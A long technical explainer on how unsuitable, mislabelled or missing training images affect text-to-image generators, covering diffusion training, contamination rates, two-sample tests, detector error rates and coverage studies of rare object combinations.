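# How out-of-distribution training data changes the output of text-to-image generators, and how to detect it

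## How a text-to-image generator learns from its training images

A text-to-image generator is a program that turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX and Nano Banana are well-known examples. A generator learns what a dog looks like from example images rather than from hand-written rules. Its builders collect a very large number of captioned images, often by crawling the web, and adjust the numbers inside a neural network until it can turn random noise into pictures that resemble the collection. Large collections nearly always include images that the builders would not have picked by hand, such as blurred images, images with the wrong caption, and images made by another generator.

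Many different images can fit a prompt such as "a dog running down a snowy hill", and there is no single correct one. *An Introduction to Flow Matching and Diffusion Models* (Holderrieth and Erives, 2026) therefore describes generation as sampling. Each prompt has a probability distribution over all possible images, high for those that fit and low for the rest, and the generator should draw from it at random. Nobody can write this distribution down directly, so the training images serve as a sample from it.

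### Training pairs and the text encoder

A text-to-image generator learns from training pairs, each made up of an image and the caption used with it in training. In *i1*, Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026) built an open generator of the same name and ran most of their experiments on 168 million images from twelve public datasets, with 98 million coming from a single dataset. Captions used to be whatever text accompanied the image on its web page. Most builders now use a second AI model to write them, as Zeng and colleagues did to produce one long paragraph per image. A caption can therefore be wrong because a web author was careless or because the captioning model made a mistake.

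Before training, a text encoder turns each caption into lists of numbers. The encoder is a separate network that someone else has usually trained already, and it stays fixed while the generator learns. The same encoder processes the prompt when the generator makes an image. Early generators relied on CLIP, which learned from captioned images to place each image close to its caption in a shared space of numbers, and far from other images and captions. Newer generators often use language models instead.

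Most large generators also compress each image to a much smaller grid of numbers, because a colour image of 1024 by 1024 pixels consists of about three million numbers. They carry out all the steps described below on the compressed version, then expand the result to a full-size image.

### Adding noise and learning to remove it

The dominant method is diffusion. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) summarises it as a fixed process that gradually turns data into noise and a learned process that turns noise back into data. The learned process relies on a network called the denoiser, which takes a noisy image and a caption and estimates the clean image.

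One step of training goes as follows. The training program draws a pair from the collection, picks a noise level σ at random, and adds to every number in the image a random number from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The denoiser produces its estimate, the program compares that estimate with the original, and it shifts the network's weights slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2022), in *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models*, give the quantity that training reduces. With the caption and a weight for each noise level written in, it is

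L = E [ λ(σ) · ‖ D(x + n; σ, c) − x ‖² ]

where

- x is the clean training image, as a long list of numbers, and c is its encoded caption;
- n is the added noise and σ its standard deviation;
- D is the denoiser;
- the double bars with the square mean that one subtracts the clean image from the estimate, number by number, squares the differences and adds them up;
- λ(σ) is a weight by which the builders make some noise levels count for more than others;
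- E is the average over all training pairs, noise levels and random draws of noise.

In a standard experiment with i1, this step ran 500,000 times on 512 images at a time, so each of the 168 million pairs was used about one and a half times on average. The formula does not distinguish good training images from bad ones.

When several clean images could lie behind the same noisy one, the estimate with the smallest expected squared error is their average, weighted by how probable each is. If image A has probability 0.7 and image B has 0.3, the best output is 0.7A + 0.3B, which looks like a double exposure. Karras and colleagues computed the ideal denoiser for CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs, and found that its output approaches the average of the dataset as the noise grows.

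### From pure noise to a picture

For this reason a single pass through the denoiser, starting from pure noise, would yield only a smear, and generators proceed in many small steps. They begin with random noise at the highest level. In Karras and colleagues' settings that level is 80, while the images themselves vary with a standard deviation of only 0.5, so nothing of any image would survive in it. In the simplest scheme, a step from noise level σ down to a lower level σ′ turns the current noisy image z into

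z′ = D + (σ′/σ) · (z − D)

where D is the denoiser's estimate for z. The step keeps the estimate and shrinks everything else. Going from 80 to 40 halves the remainder, and the last step goes to zero and leaves the estimate alone. With a somewhat more refined rule, Karras and colleagues needed 35 runs of the network per image on CIFAR-10.

Daras, Klivans and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ambient Diffusion Omni* that the overall layout and subject are settled first, at high noise levels, and the fine detail later, at low ones. A blurred training image lacks only the fine detail, so it may still be a fair example at high noise levels but a poor one at low levels.

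### Guidance

Denoising with a caption gives images that fit the prompt only loosely, and nearly all generators therefore use guidance, a setting at generation time that pushes the image harder towards the prompt. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced the usual form. During training the program replaces the caption by an empty one in a random share of cases, so that the same network learns to denoise both with and without a caption. At generation time the sampler runs it both ways and exaggerates the difference:

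D_guided = D(z; σ, ∅) + s · [ D(z; σ, c) − D(z; σ, ∅) ]

Here ∅ is the empty caption and s is the guidance scale. At s = 1 the formula reduces to ordinary denoising with the caption, and larger values extrapolate beyond it. This improves individual images and matches them more closely to the prompt, but reduces variety. Holderrieth and Erives report that almost every AI-generated image in circulation was made with a scale of 4 or more, and Zeng and colleagues used 12. Holderrieth and Erives also note that above 1 the outputs may not follow the distribution that the training pairs define for the prompt. Strong guidance can therefore make a generator's images look alike even when its training data has no flaws, and an investigator who overlooks the guidance scale may wrongly blame the data.

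### Flow matching, pretraining and fine-tuning

Most leading generators now train with flow matching, according to Zeng and colleagues. This method blends image and noise in the proportions t and 1 − t, and the network estimates the "velocity" that leads from noise to image, which is the difference between the two. The blend and the velocity together determine the clean image, so estimating the velocity is another form of denoising. *Diffusion Models and Gaussian Flow Matching* (Gao, Hoogeboom and colleagues, 2025) shows that with Gaussian noise, diffusion and flow matching describe the same kind of model, with different noise schedules and different weights in the loss. *Training Flow Matching* (Gagneux, Martin and colleagues, 2026) shows that standard flow matching minimises the squared denoising error times 1/(1 − t)², which puts heavy emphasis on nearly clean images. The choice of weight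 changed image quality in that paper's experiments. Findings about how training data affects a diffusion model are therefore a good guide to a flow-matching model, though the numbers are unlikely to carry over exactly.

Training usually happens in stages. Pretraining is the long first run on the largest collection, often at low resolution. Fine-tuning trains the finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of images, perhaps to raise general quality or to teach it one product or one artist's style. A hundred bad images would be a negligible share of 168 million, but a tenth of a fine-tuning set of a thousand.

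### The images the builders want and the images they have

The target distribution, written p, is the range of images that the builders want the generator to produce, in the proportions they want. The builders choose p based on what the generator is for, so a photograph of a beetle could belong in p for a general generator but not for a tool for furniture catalogues. Because the network learns from image-caption pairs, p has to cover both images and captions.

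The training set follows p only in part. The usual way to write this down, which Daras and colleagues also adopt in essence, is as a mixture:

training distribution = (1 − ε) p + ε q

Here q is the distribution of the training pairs that do not belong, and ε is the contamination rate, their share of all training pairs. With ε = 0.02, a collection of 168 million pairs contains about 3.4 million that do not belong. Gathering more data from the same source does not fix the contamination, because a larger sample approximates the same mixture more closely. A network that fits the mixture well will reproduce some of q along with p.

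The letter q stands for very different things in different studies:

- A wrong caption. Chen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Slight Corruption in Pre-training Data Makes Better Diffusion Models*, produced these on purpose by swapping the captions of two pairs. Both images and both texts remain perfectly ordinary, and only the match between them is wrong.
- A degraded image, such as a photograph with motion blur or heavy JPEG compression.
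- An off-subject image, such as the beetle in the furniture catalogue.
- An AI-generated image, for instance a Midjourney picture that a web crawler collected along with real photographs. Some builders want these: Zeng and colleagues included three such datasets deliberately.
- Unwanted content, such as a pornographic photograph that slipped past a filter.
- A planted image. Someone might upload pictures of cats with the caption "a photo of a dog", in the hope that a crawler collects them and that a later model draws cats when users ask for dogs.
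- A missing or rare subject. ImageNet-22K, a large collection of labelled photographs, contains few images with writing in them, and the models that Zeng and colleagues trained on it alone were poor at rendering text.

The missing subject does not really fit the formula, because nothing has been added to the collection. ε can be zero even when the part that should follow p has gaps. Builders therefore have to check coverage separately. Coverage is how fully the training set includes the subjects and combinations of subjects that the target calls for.

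### Unusual images, harmful images and unusual prompts

Here, an out-of-distribution image is a training image that would be very unlikely under the target distribution p. This differs from a statistical outlier, which is an image unlike the rest of the training set. Software can find outliers without knowing what the builders want, so it can flag images they want and miss ones they don't. For example, a general collection might contain forty photographs of pangolins and two million stock photographs with an agency's watermark. The pangolin photographs are outliers, but the builders would like more of them. The watermarked photographs are unlikely under p, yet they form a large, tight cluster that no outlier detector would flag, and the generator may well learn to draw watermarks from them. Even an image that is unlikely under p may be harmless, because it may be too rare to affect the generator,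 or useful at some noise levels, like the blurred photograph above.

Prompts can also be out of distribution, and the resulting failures can look like those caused by bad training images. Zeng and colleagues trained a model on ImageNet-22K with long captions only, and it scored 0.17 on GenEval, a benchmark with short prompts. Repeating each prompt twelve times, which adds length but no information, raised the score to 0.49. When a language model expanded the prompts into full paragraphs, the score reached 0.73. The weights and training images were the same in all three tests, so the differences in score came from the prompts.

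### Two common measures, and the question

Researchers mostly judge the effect of training data with two automatic scores. FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, comes from *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017). To compute it, one runs a set of real images and a set of generated ones through Inception, an image-recognition network, summarises each set's features by their mean μ and covariance Σ, and takes

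FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2 (Σ₁^½ Σ₂ Σ₁^½)^½ )

where Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. Lower values mean that the two sets are more alike as sets, although, as Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, stress, a lower FID need not mean better individual pictures.

The CLIP score measures how well one image matches its caption, and higher is better. It is the cosine of the angle between CLIP's encodings of the image and the caption, with negative values set to zero. *CLIPScore* (2021) multiplies this by 2.5 to spread typical values more evenly between 0 and 1.

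An average over many prompts can hide large effects on a few of them, because the contamination rate is itself an average over the whole collection. Suppose that a collection of 100 million image-caption pairs contains 100 planted pairs, and that only 300 other captions mention the same subject. The contamination rate is one in a million, but the planted pairs make up a quarter of the pairs whose captions resemble a prompt about that subject. This share is the per-prompt contamination. A batch of stray images may therefore spoil the outputs generally, spoil them only for certain prompts, or make no detectable difference. It may also improve them. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, models trained with a small share of wrong captions, up to 7.5%, reached a better FID than models trained with clean ones.

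## Comparing the training set with the images you want

An investigator who suspects that unsuitable images are harming a generator can compare the training set with the target distribution before training anything. This involves writing a description of the target distribution, collecting a reference set of images that follow it, and measuring how the training set differs from the reference set. These measurements do not show whether a difference harms the output.

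### Writing down the target

A usable target is a list of requirements for the images you want, specific enough that someone can check images against it. It gives the subjects and their proportions, the styles, the minimum technical quality, the combinations of subjects that users will ask for, and the kind of prompt they will type. For example, a furniture company can check whether a tenth of its training images show food, whether any have visible watermarks, and whether every type of chair appears in every colour the company sells, but it can't check a training set against "attractive pictures of many things" because that is too vague.

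Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026), in *MONET*, used CLIP to match each image in an open training set of 103.8 million image-text pairs with about 2,700 class names. This gave the estimate they consider more representative: 25.3% objects, 22.5% people, 16.5% nature, 15.8% urban scenes, 10.5% food and drink, and 9.3% design and graphics. An object detector with only 80 categories gave 41.3% objects, 35.3% people and 2.1% design for the same set, partly because "book" was its only category that counted as design. An investigator therefore has to use the same labelling tool on the reference set and the training set, or a difference between tools will look like a difference between images.

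The target also includes captions. *A Prompt Log Analysis of Text-to-Image Generation Systems* (2023) compared users' prompts with a million captions from LAION-400M, a web-crawled collection used to train early generators. The captions contained only 43.17% of the terms in DiffusionDB, a large set of Stable Diffusion prompts, and 25.94% of the terms in a set of Midjourney prompts. These figures are out of date because they concern captions copied from web pages. For MONET, Aubin and colleagues had several models write new captions and found that the short ones from one model closely match typical prompts. The comparison takes little effort, and builders can repeat it with their own captions and their users' prompts.

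The reference set should follow the written proportions and include ordinary images as well as beautiful ones. If the investigator picks only the most striking photographs, the reference becomes narrower than the target, and every later test will count acceptable images as departures. Someone also has to look at the reference images, because a crawl from a "trusted" site can have the same faults as the training set. Duplicates are common, and the investigator has to remove them before any comparison. Aubin and colleagues removed about 19.7 million exact or nearly exact copies within their sources, and about 7 million more after merging the sources.

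### Testing whether the two sets differ

The usual way to test whether two sets of images differ is to train a classifier to tell them apart. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) describes the steps. The investigator takes equal numbers of reference and training images, labels each with the set it came from, shuffles them, and holds some out. The investigator then trains a classifier on the rest to predict which set an image came from. The test result is the classifier's accuracy on the held-out images. If both sets follow the same distribution, accuracy should be near 50%.

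If the two sets of images do not differ, the classifier's accuracy will vary around 50% by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1/(2√n), where n is the number of held-out images (*Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps*, 2022). With n = 10,000 that is 0.005, so an accuracy of 0.65 is thirty standard deviations above chance. With this many images, nearly any difference is statistically significant, so the size of the difference is more useful than its significance.

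Accuracy converts into a distance between the two distributions. Let A be the group of all possible images that the classifier assigns to the training set. With balanced classes, the accuracy a is the average of two shares, namely the training images that fall in A and the reference images that do not:

a = ½ · P_train(A) + ½ · ( 1 − P_ref(A) )

Rearranging gives

P_train(A) − P_ref(A) = 2a − 1

The total variation distance is the largest difference, over all groups of images, between the share of training images and the share of reference images that fall in the group. The images the classifier labels as training images are one such group, so if its accuracy is a, the distance is at least 2a − 1. An accuracy of 0.65 gives 2 × 0.65 − 1 = 0.30. For instance, the classifier might label 70% of training images and 40% of reference images as training images. If the distance is 0.30, you would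 have to replace at least 30% of the training images to make the training set follow the reference distribution. With 10,000 held-out images, sampling error makes this lower bound uncertain by about 0.02 either way.

The distance reflects both wrong proportions and unwanted images, so a distance of 0.30 does not mean that 30% of the training images are bad. If the target has 30% photographs of people and the training set has 60%, the distance is at least 0.30 even if the builders would gladly keep every photograph. Only looking at the images can separate the two causes. A sensible place to start is with the training images that the classifier most confidently assigns to the training set.

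High accuracies are also normal. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) trained networks to tell apart three large image datasets chosen from six well-known ones. Chance accuracy would be one third, but all 20 possible combinations gave more than 62%, 16 gave more than 80%, and the highest reached 92.7%. Several of these datasets are broad web collections that a person would struggle to tell apart. An accuracy of 0.65 between a training set and a carefully chosen reference set therefore does not by itself indicate a problem.

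Low accuracy is also weak reassurance because it gives only a lower bound on the difference between the datasets, and a poor classifier can miss a large difference. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, accuracy rose with the number of images used to train the classifier. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) repeated one of the comparisons with about 23% of the original training length and got 82.0% instead of 84.7%. Two teams can therefore report different distances for the same pair of datasets just because one trained its classifier for longer.

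*Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* also describes how to find out what the classifier relies on. It transforms all the images so that only one kind of information survives, then trains a new classifier on them. A depth map, for example, keeps the spatial layout of a scene and discards its texture. If accuracy stays high on depth maps, the two sets differ in layout. The simplest application is to resave all images at one size and compression setting before the test. Otherwise the classifier may learn only that the reference photographs came from a different camera or website. Builders who care about compression can run the test with and without resaving, or compare the sets after adding noise, which the section on blurred and damaged images covers.

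The test is poor at finding rare faults. If 1% of the training set is contaminated and the rest follows the target exactly, the distance is at most 0.01, and even the best possible classifier would reach only 0.505 accuracy. The test would need about 90,000 held-out images for that accuracy to be three standard deviations above chance. It would miss a hundred planted images. It also can't detect wrong captions unless the classifier is given each image together with its caption.

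### Screening single images

Rare faults call for a detector, a program that scores each image for one particular defect. MONET is a well-documented example of detectors used on a large collection. Aubin and colleagues cut 2.9 billion raw pairs to a merged pool of 121.1 million, mostly by dropping images under 512 by 512 pixels and those that an aesthetic model scored low. They then removed unsafe images and duplicates, then images from the web addresses of known stock-photo agencies, and finally images with watermarks.

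Their own watermark detector gives each image a score from 0 to 1. The cut-off of 0.34, which they set by hand, removed 2.70 million images. They then ran LAION's publicly available detector as well and removed any image that either detector flagged. This removed about 0.66 million more, for a total of 3.36 million, about 3% of the images that had reached this stage.

The second detector raised the number of removals by about a quarter. Some of the 0.66 million additional images probably carry watermarks that the first detector missed, and others are probably clean images that the second flagged by mistake. Aubin and colleagues do not give an error rate for either detector, so the split is unknown. They sorted the images into bands by score and inspected examples. Images below the cut-off showed no visible watermark, those just above it tended to have a single small mark in a corner, and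 those with the highest scores had several. The researchers acknowledge that their cautious settings may remove compliant images.

Checks for other defects can fail in different ways. Common blur measures look for a lack of sharp edges, so they also flag fog and portraits with soft backgrounds. A JPEG file contains the compression settings from its most recent save, and these can look fine even when an earlier save left the picture full of blocks. AI origin may be the hardest to detect, since a good generated image may have no visible defect. Metadata can reveal the origin of some images, but many websites strip it on upload, and a detector trained on older generators may miss the output of newer ones. About 13% of MONET is AI-generated, but Aubin and colleagues didn't need a detector for those images because they knowingly made or collected them and tagged them by source.

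Checking where images came from can find some that checking their pixels would miss. The address filter removed 2.42 million images from stock-photo sites. Many had visible watermarks, but most of those from Unsplash and Pexels had none, so a watermark detector would not have found them. Aubin and colleagues excluded these images because of their source, which does not establish whether they are unlikely under the target.

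### Why half of the flagged images may be fine

Even an accurate detector can wrongly flag many images when the defect is rare. If 1% of a collection of 8 million images are bad, a detector that catches 95% of the bad images and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones will flag 76,000 bad images and 79,200 good ones.

| | Images | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 80,000 | 76,000 | 4,000 |
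| Good | 7,920,000 | 79,200 | 7,840,800 |
| Total | 8,000,000 | 155,200 | 7,844,800 |

The detector flags 76,000 bad images and 79,200 good ones, so slightly more than half of the flagged images are good. If only 0.1% of the collection were bad, it would flag 7,600 bad images and 79,920 good ones, and fewer than one in eleven flagged images would be bad.

How much this matters depends on what the builders do with the flags. For removing images it may matter little. Deleting everything flagged costs 1% of the good images and brings the contamination rate down from 1% to about 0.05%. For measuring contamination it matters a lot, because 1.94% of the collection has a flag, nearly twice the true rate. With known error rates one can correct for this:

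contamination rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example this gives (0.0194 − 0.01) / (0.95 − 0.01) = 0.01, which is the true rate. To use the correction, people have to measure the detector's error rates on the same collection by looking at a random sample of flagged and unflagged images. The unflagged sample has to be large because only one unflagged image in about 1,960 is bad here. A check of 500 will most likely find none and wrongly suggest that the detector misses nothing.

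Using two detectors, as Aubin and colleagues did, removes more of the bad images but also more of the good ones. If the second detector had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, the pair would miss 200 bad images instead of 4,000 and wrongly flag about 157,600 good ones instead of 79,200. Real detectors tend to share some of their mistakes, so both changes would be smaller.

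False alarms also tend to cluster in certain kinds of image. When Aubin and colleagues looked at images just above the cut-off of one of their nudity detectors, they found mostly mildly unsafe or even harmless pictures, typically of nudity in sculptures and paintings. Losing 1% of the whole collection could therefore mean losing half of the classical statues. Their duplicate detector had a similar weakness with charts, which would help a model learn to draw text. It gave two bar charts with entirely different data a similarity of 0.92, far above the 0.75 at which they discarded one of the images. Removing images can thus leave gaps in a training set and even make the model worse, as the section on blurred and damaged images discusses. Even a strict filter may not eliminate unwanted outputs, as the section after next discusses using training experiments from *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff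 and colleagues, 2026).

### Counting what the training set contains

Detectors find images that don't belong in the training set, while a coverage check looks for wanted images that are missing from it. The obvious method is to list the subjects and combinations in the target, then count the captions that mention each.

However, captions don't mention everything in an image. *How Many Images Does It Take?* (2024) ran a face detector on 100,000 random LAION images to look for ten celebrities. It concluded that counting caption mentions is reasonable, because the worst case missed only 0.051% of images. That percentage is of all 100,000 images. The worst case was Abraham Lincoln, whose face appeared in 52 images but whose name appeared in only one caption. The caption count therefore missed 51 of his 52 images and greatly underestimates how well the collection covers him.

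Captions can also mention things that the image does not show. *The Association Between Training Data and Text-to-Image Generation Capabilities* (2024) uses this discrepancy to predict whether a prompt will succeed. Its measure, the training appearance ratio, is the number of training images that depict certain entities divided by the number of captions that mention them. If 1,000 captions mention a cat, a piano and an umbrella, but only 400 images show all three, the ratio is 0.4. The paper found that prompts with higher ratios succeeded more often, and that the ratio correlated with success more strongly than earlier measures based on frequency alone. A low ratio may predict failure without causing it, because small or odd-looking objects could be hard both to recognise in training images and to draw.

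Combinations are where counts get thin. A subject might occur in a million captions and still almost never appear alongside another common subject. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025), which deals with CLIP and models built on it rather than with generators, separates the two by using pointwise mutual information:

PMI(x, y) = log [ P(x and y) / ( P(x) · P(y) ) ]

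Suppose that in 100 million captions, "dog" occurs in 1 million and "piano" in 200,000. If the words were independent, 2,000 captions would contain both. If only 20 do, the pair is a hundred times rarer than expected by chance, and its pointwise mutual information (PMI) is strongly negative. *DOS* (2025) found that pairs of objects with different typical backgrounds share a caption significantly less often than pairs with similar backgrounds, and that generators often fail on the pairs with different backgrounds. It attributes these failures only partly to the training data.

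### Does a horse ride an astronaut?

The best-known example of a rare combination is "a horse riding an astronaut", which older generators tended to draw as an astronaut riding a horse. The popular explanation was that their training data contained so many riders on horses that they could not draw the reverse. Lovering and Pavlick (2023), in *Training Priors Predict Text-To-Image Model Performance*, tested this explanation on Stable Diffusion 2.1. They searched about 1.3 billion training captions for triads of subject, verb and object, wrote prompts for 769 triads, generated one image for each, and had five people rate how well it matched the prompt. They then fitted a regression to predict the rating, scaled from 0 to 1, from the logarithms of several counts.

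When the reverse triad never occurred in training, ratings were 0.31 higher for each tenfold increase in the requested triad's count. Of the 26 prompts whose triad occurred more than a hundred times, 18 succeeded. These results fit the popular explanation.

A horse riding an astronaut is an example of the opposite case, where the requested triad is rare or absent and its reverse is common. Ratings were generally low in this case, but when the requested triad was unseen, the count of the reverse triad made no significant difference (an effect of −0.06, p = 0.38). The role each word usually plays mattered more. A ball chasing a dog comes out badly mainly because balls are usually the thing that someone chases, hits or throws, whatever the other noun is. When both orders had occurred and the prompt asked for the more common one, a frequent reverse triad did go with clearly lower ratings (−0.40).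 Lovering and Pavlick conclude that they have no strong evidence that generators fail to show a horse riding an astronaut because the reverse is so common.

The counts are rough because the parser found a triad in only about 10% of the captions, and in a check of 100 parsed captions, 36 should not have yielded one. The study also used only Stable Diffusion 2.1, which is now several generations old. Aubin and colleagues list many generators' scores on GenEval, the short-prompt benchmark from the previous section. On its test of the relative positions of objects, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 0.04, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium 0.34 and Qwen-Image 0.76. On counting, the same three scored 0.35, 0.63 and 0.89. A count threshold measured on Stable Diffusion 2.1 is therefore of little use for a current model, even if the underlying tendency persists.

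### Skew and missing combinations

Generators may do better on things that are common in the training data partly because common things also tend to be simple. For example, LAION captions mention small numbers of objects much more often than large ones, and Stable Diffusion 3 draws small numbers more reliably, which could be an effect of either frequency or simplicity. In *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of frequency by training small models from scratch on computer-rendered scenes of spheres and cubes. One version of each training set had the same number of images for every object count, and another had the same skew as LAION.

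The skew made little difference. With 2,000 images, the models memorised the training set and counted almost perfectly. With 10,000 or 50,000 images, they counted badly on both versions of the training set, and with 100,000 their accuracy largely recovered. Placing the objects on a fixed grid, which simplifies the scenes, raised accuracy on both versions. In scenes with only two objects, the models got colours and positions right more than 90% of the time, even when some were rare in the training set. Crowded scenes were a larger problem than the skew, but an investigator who saw only the correlation in LAION would have spent the budget on adding pictures of nine spheres to balance the counts.

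Missing combinations did far more damage than skewed frequencies. Jeong and colleagues paired ten values of one property with ten of another, such as colours with counts, and left up to 80 of the 100 combinations out of training while keeping the number of training images about the same. Accuracy on the missing combinations fell as more were left out, at every dataset size. It fell most for relative positions and least for colours.

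An earlier study by Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Skews in the Phenomenon Space Hinder Generalization in Text-to-Image Generation*, looked at which combinations are missing as well as how many. It defines two measures:

- Completeness is the share of objects that appear at least once in a given position, averaged over positions. If a mug never stands on the left in any training image, completeness is below 1.
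- Balance is how evenly each object is spread over the positions, measured by entropy and averaged over objects. An object that is on the left in half of its images scores 1, one that is there in 90% of them scores about 0.47, and one that is always there scores 0.

Both measures apply separately to positions in the image, such as left and right, and positions in the caption, such as subject and object. Chang and colleagues trained models on pairs of simple icons, one above the other, and tested them on pairs missing from training. The models reached 100% accuracy when the data was complete and balanced, but never did when some icons were always absent from one of the two image positions. In that case, accuracy for small sets of icons stalled below 50%. The same faults in the captions mostly just delayed learning.

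They repeated the test on photographs of two household objects side by side, with far less data (308 images of 15 objects before subsampling). Accuracy ranged from about 10% to 49% depending on the skew in the images, and was highest when the data was fully complete and balanced. However, the lowest score came from a set that was complete but unbalanced, and some incomplete sets did better, which is unsurprising with so few photographs.

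Chang and colleagues also found that plain coverage, the share of all possible arrangements that occur at least once, was a poor predictor of success. This seems to contradict *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (Sethi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), which found that coverage matters more than the number of images. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues trained small models on drawings of geometric shapes and tested combinations absent from training. In one experiment they fixed the total at 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 images of four shapes in eight colours. Including more of the 32 combinations, with fewer images of each, consistently raised accuracy on the missing ones, while adding images of the same combinations brought no consistent gain. With 10,000 images spread over 75% of the combinations, about 417 each, the models got every missing combination right.

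For other pairs of properties, the experiments used the same number of images per combination, so covering more combinations also made the training set larger. The results below therefore reflect both effects. Each result is the percentage of images in which the property in brackets was correct, for combinations absent from training.

| Properties combined | 25% coverage | 50% coverage | 75% coverage |
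|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape (shape) | 93.2 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Colour and count (count) | 38.2 | 37.7 | 97.4 |
| Position and size (size) | 46.3 | 96.0 | 99.7 |
| Position and rotation (rotation) | 5.6 | 73.8 | 100.0 |
| Size and shape (size) | 26.2 | 50.5 | 72.3 |
| Shape and count (count) | 69.6 | 83.7 | 46.4 |
| Shape and count (shape) | 13.3 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Shape and count was the only pair in which neither property improved. Most of the failed images showed touching objects, which the measuring program counts as one oddly shaped object.

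The two studies disagree less about coverage than they seem to. Chang and colleagues built some of their training sets with high coverage overall but with certain objects always in one position. Sethi and colleagues drew combinations at random and made sure that every value occurred at least once. In both studies, the result seems to depend on how many different partners or positions each item has. Sethi and colleagues measured this directly. When each shape appeared in two colours on average, accuracy on combinations missing from the training set was near 40%. With four colours it was between 59% and 100%, and with six or more it was 100%. I would not apply these numbers to photographs, but partners are easy to count in any list of subjects, and the count is more useful to the builders than the total number of images.

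Seeing an attribute in combination with others does not help a model produce values outside the training range. Sethi and colleagues trained a model on circles with a radius of 5 to 20 pixels, and it could draw circles with a radius of up to about 24 pixels. Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 images did not extend that range. If you want images of crowds of fifty people, training images of groups of three to ten are unlikely to be enough.

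The 2026 experiments support the older view that missing combinations cause failures, but they weaken the view that low frequency alone does so. They used small models and artificial images. Jeong and colleagues also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3 on about 1,500 more realistic images, after which it handled relative positions better but counted worse. That doesn't test how gaps in a web-scale pretraining set affect output. Neither study tested the training appearance ratio.

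All of these counts cover only the items that someone thought to check. Vatsa, Bharati and Singh (2025), in *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons*, point out that training data contain almost no explicit negations. People describe what a picture shows, so hardly any caption reads "a street with no cars". Checking a list of subjects would show that streets and cars are both well covered, but would miss this gap. Real user prompts are the best protection, because they include requests that the builders would not have listed.

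## Predicting how large the effect will be

Once investigators know roughly how many unsuitable pairs a training set contains, they can estimate the effect on the output before training anything. The estimate starts from an ideal model that reproduces the distribution of its training pairs exactly. Real generators differ from this ideal in ways that can make the effect much larger or smaller.

### Per-prompt contamination

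An ideal model trained on the mixture (1 − ε) p + ε q would draw a share ε of its images from q, averaged over all the captions in the training set. For a single prompt c, however, only the pairs with that caption count. Bayes' rule gives the per-prompt contamination:

ε(c) = ε · q(c) / [ (1 − ε) · p(c) + ε · q(c) ]

Here q(c) is the share of bad pairs that have the caption c, and p(c) is the same share for good pairs.

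Suppose that 1,000 pairs in a million are bad. If their captions are distributed like those of the good pairs, then q(c) = p(c), and every prompt has a contamination rate of 0.1%. A user would need to generate about 3,000 images for a 95% chance of seeing a bad one. Suppose instead that 300 of the bad pairs share a caption with only 100 good pairs. For that prompt the formula gives 300/400, or 75%, although the overall contamination rate is still 0.1%. Attackers can concentrate bad pairs this way on purpose, as the section on planted images describes.

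Few prompts match a training caption word for word. The text encoder turns similar captions into similar numbers, so the count has to include captions that resemble the prompt, and there is no clear cutoff for how similar they must be.

The choice of captions can change the conclusion. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) compares the share of women in Stable Diffusion's pictures of 62 occupations with the share in its training images. The first comparison used all training images whose captions mention the occupation. On average, the generated images were 12.57 percentage points further from an even split than the training images, so the model seemed to exaggerate the bias in its data. Women appeared in 25% of the training images for engineers but only 10% of the generated ones.

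However, training captions tend to mention gender when it is unusual for the occupation. They mentioned it for 68% of the female mechanics and 30% of the male ones. The researchers' prompts never mentioned it. Among the engineer training images whose captions leave gender out, 10% show women, the same share as in the generated images. When Seshadri and colleagues counted only training images whose captions resembled the prompts and left gender out, the average gap fell to 4.35 points. When they used the training captions as prompts, it fell to 0.68 points.

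Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, tested the ideal model without prompts or guidance. They trained diffusion models on photographs of faces and of clothes, then compared how often each attribute occurred in 10,000 generated images with how often it occurred in real images held out from training. For attributes with a clear yes or no, the frequencies differed on average by 0.71 percentage points for faces and 0.98 for clothes. For attributes that are a matter of degree, the differences were at least 3.25 and 4.73 points. Many images lie close to the classifier's cut-off for such attributes, so a slight change in the images changes many labels. A smaller diffusion model had much larger differences, although its images were only slightly worse.

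The ideal model therefore predicts common, clear-cut attributes fairly well. But an average error of 0.7 percentage points is too large to show whether a group that makes up 0.1% of the training images also makes up 0.1% of the output.

### The ideal denoiser for a mixed training set

If one divides the clean images that could lie behind a noisy one into good and bad, the ideal denoiser's estimate is a weighted average of the estimates for the two groups:

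D(z; σ, c) = (1 − w) · D_p(z; σ, c) + w · D_q(z; σ, c)

D_p is the ideal denoiser for the good pairs alone, D_q is the one for the bad pairs alone, and w is the probability that a bad image lies behind the noisy image z:

w = ε(c) · q_σ(z | c) / [ (1 − ε(c)) · p_σ(z | c) + ε(c) · q_σ(z | c) ]

The term p_σ(z | c) is the probability density of z after adding noise σ to good images with the caption c, and q_σ(z | c) is the corresponding density for bad images with that caption.

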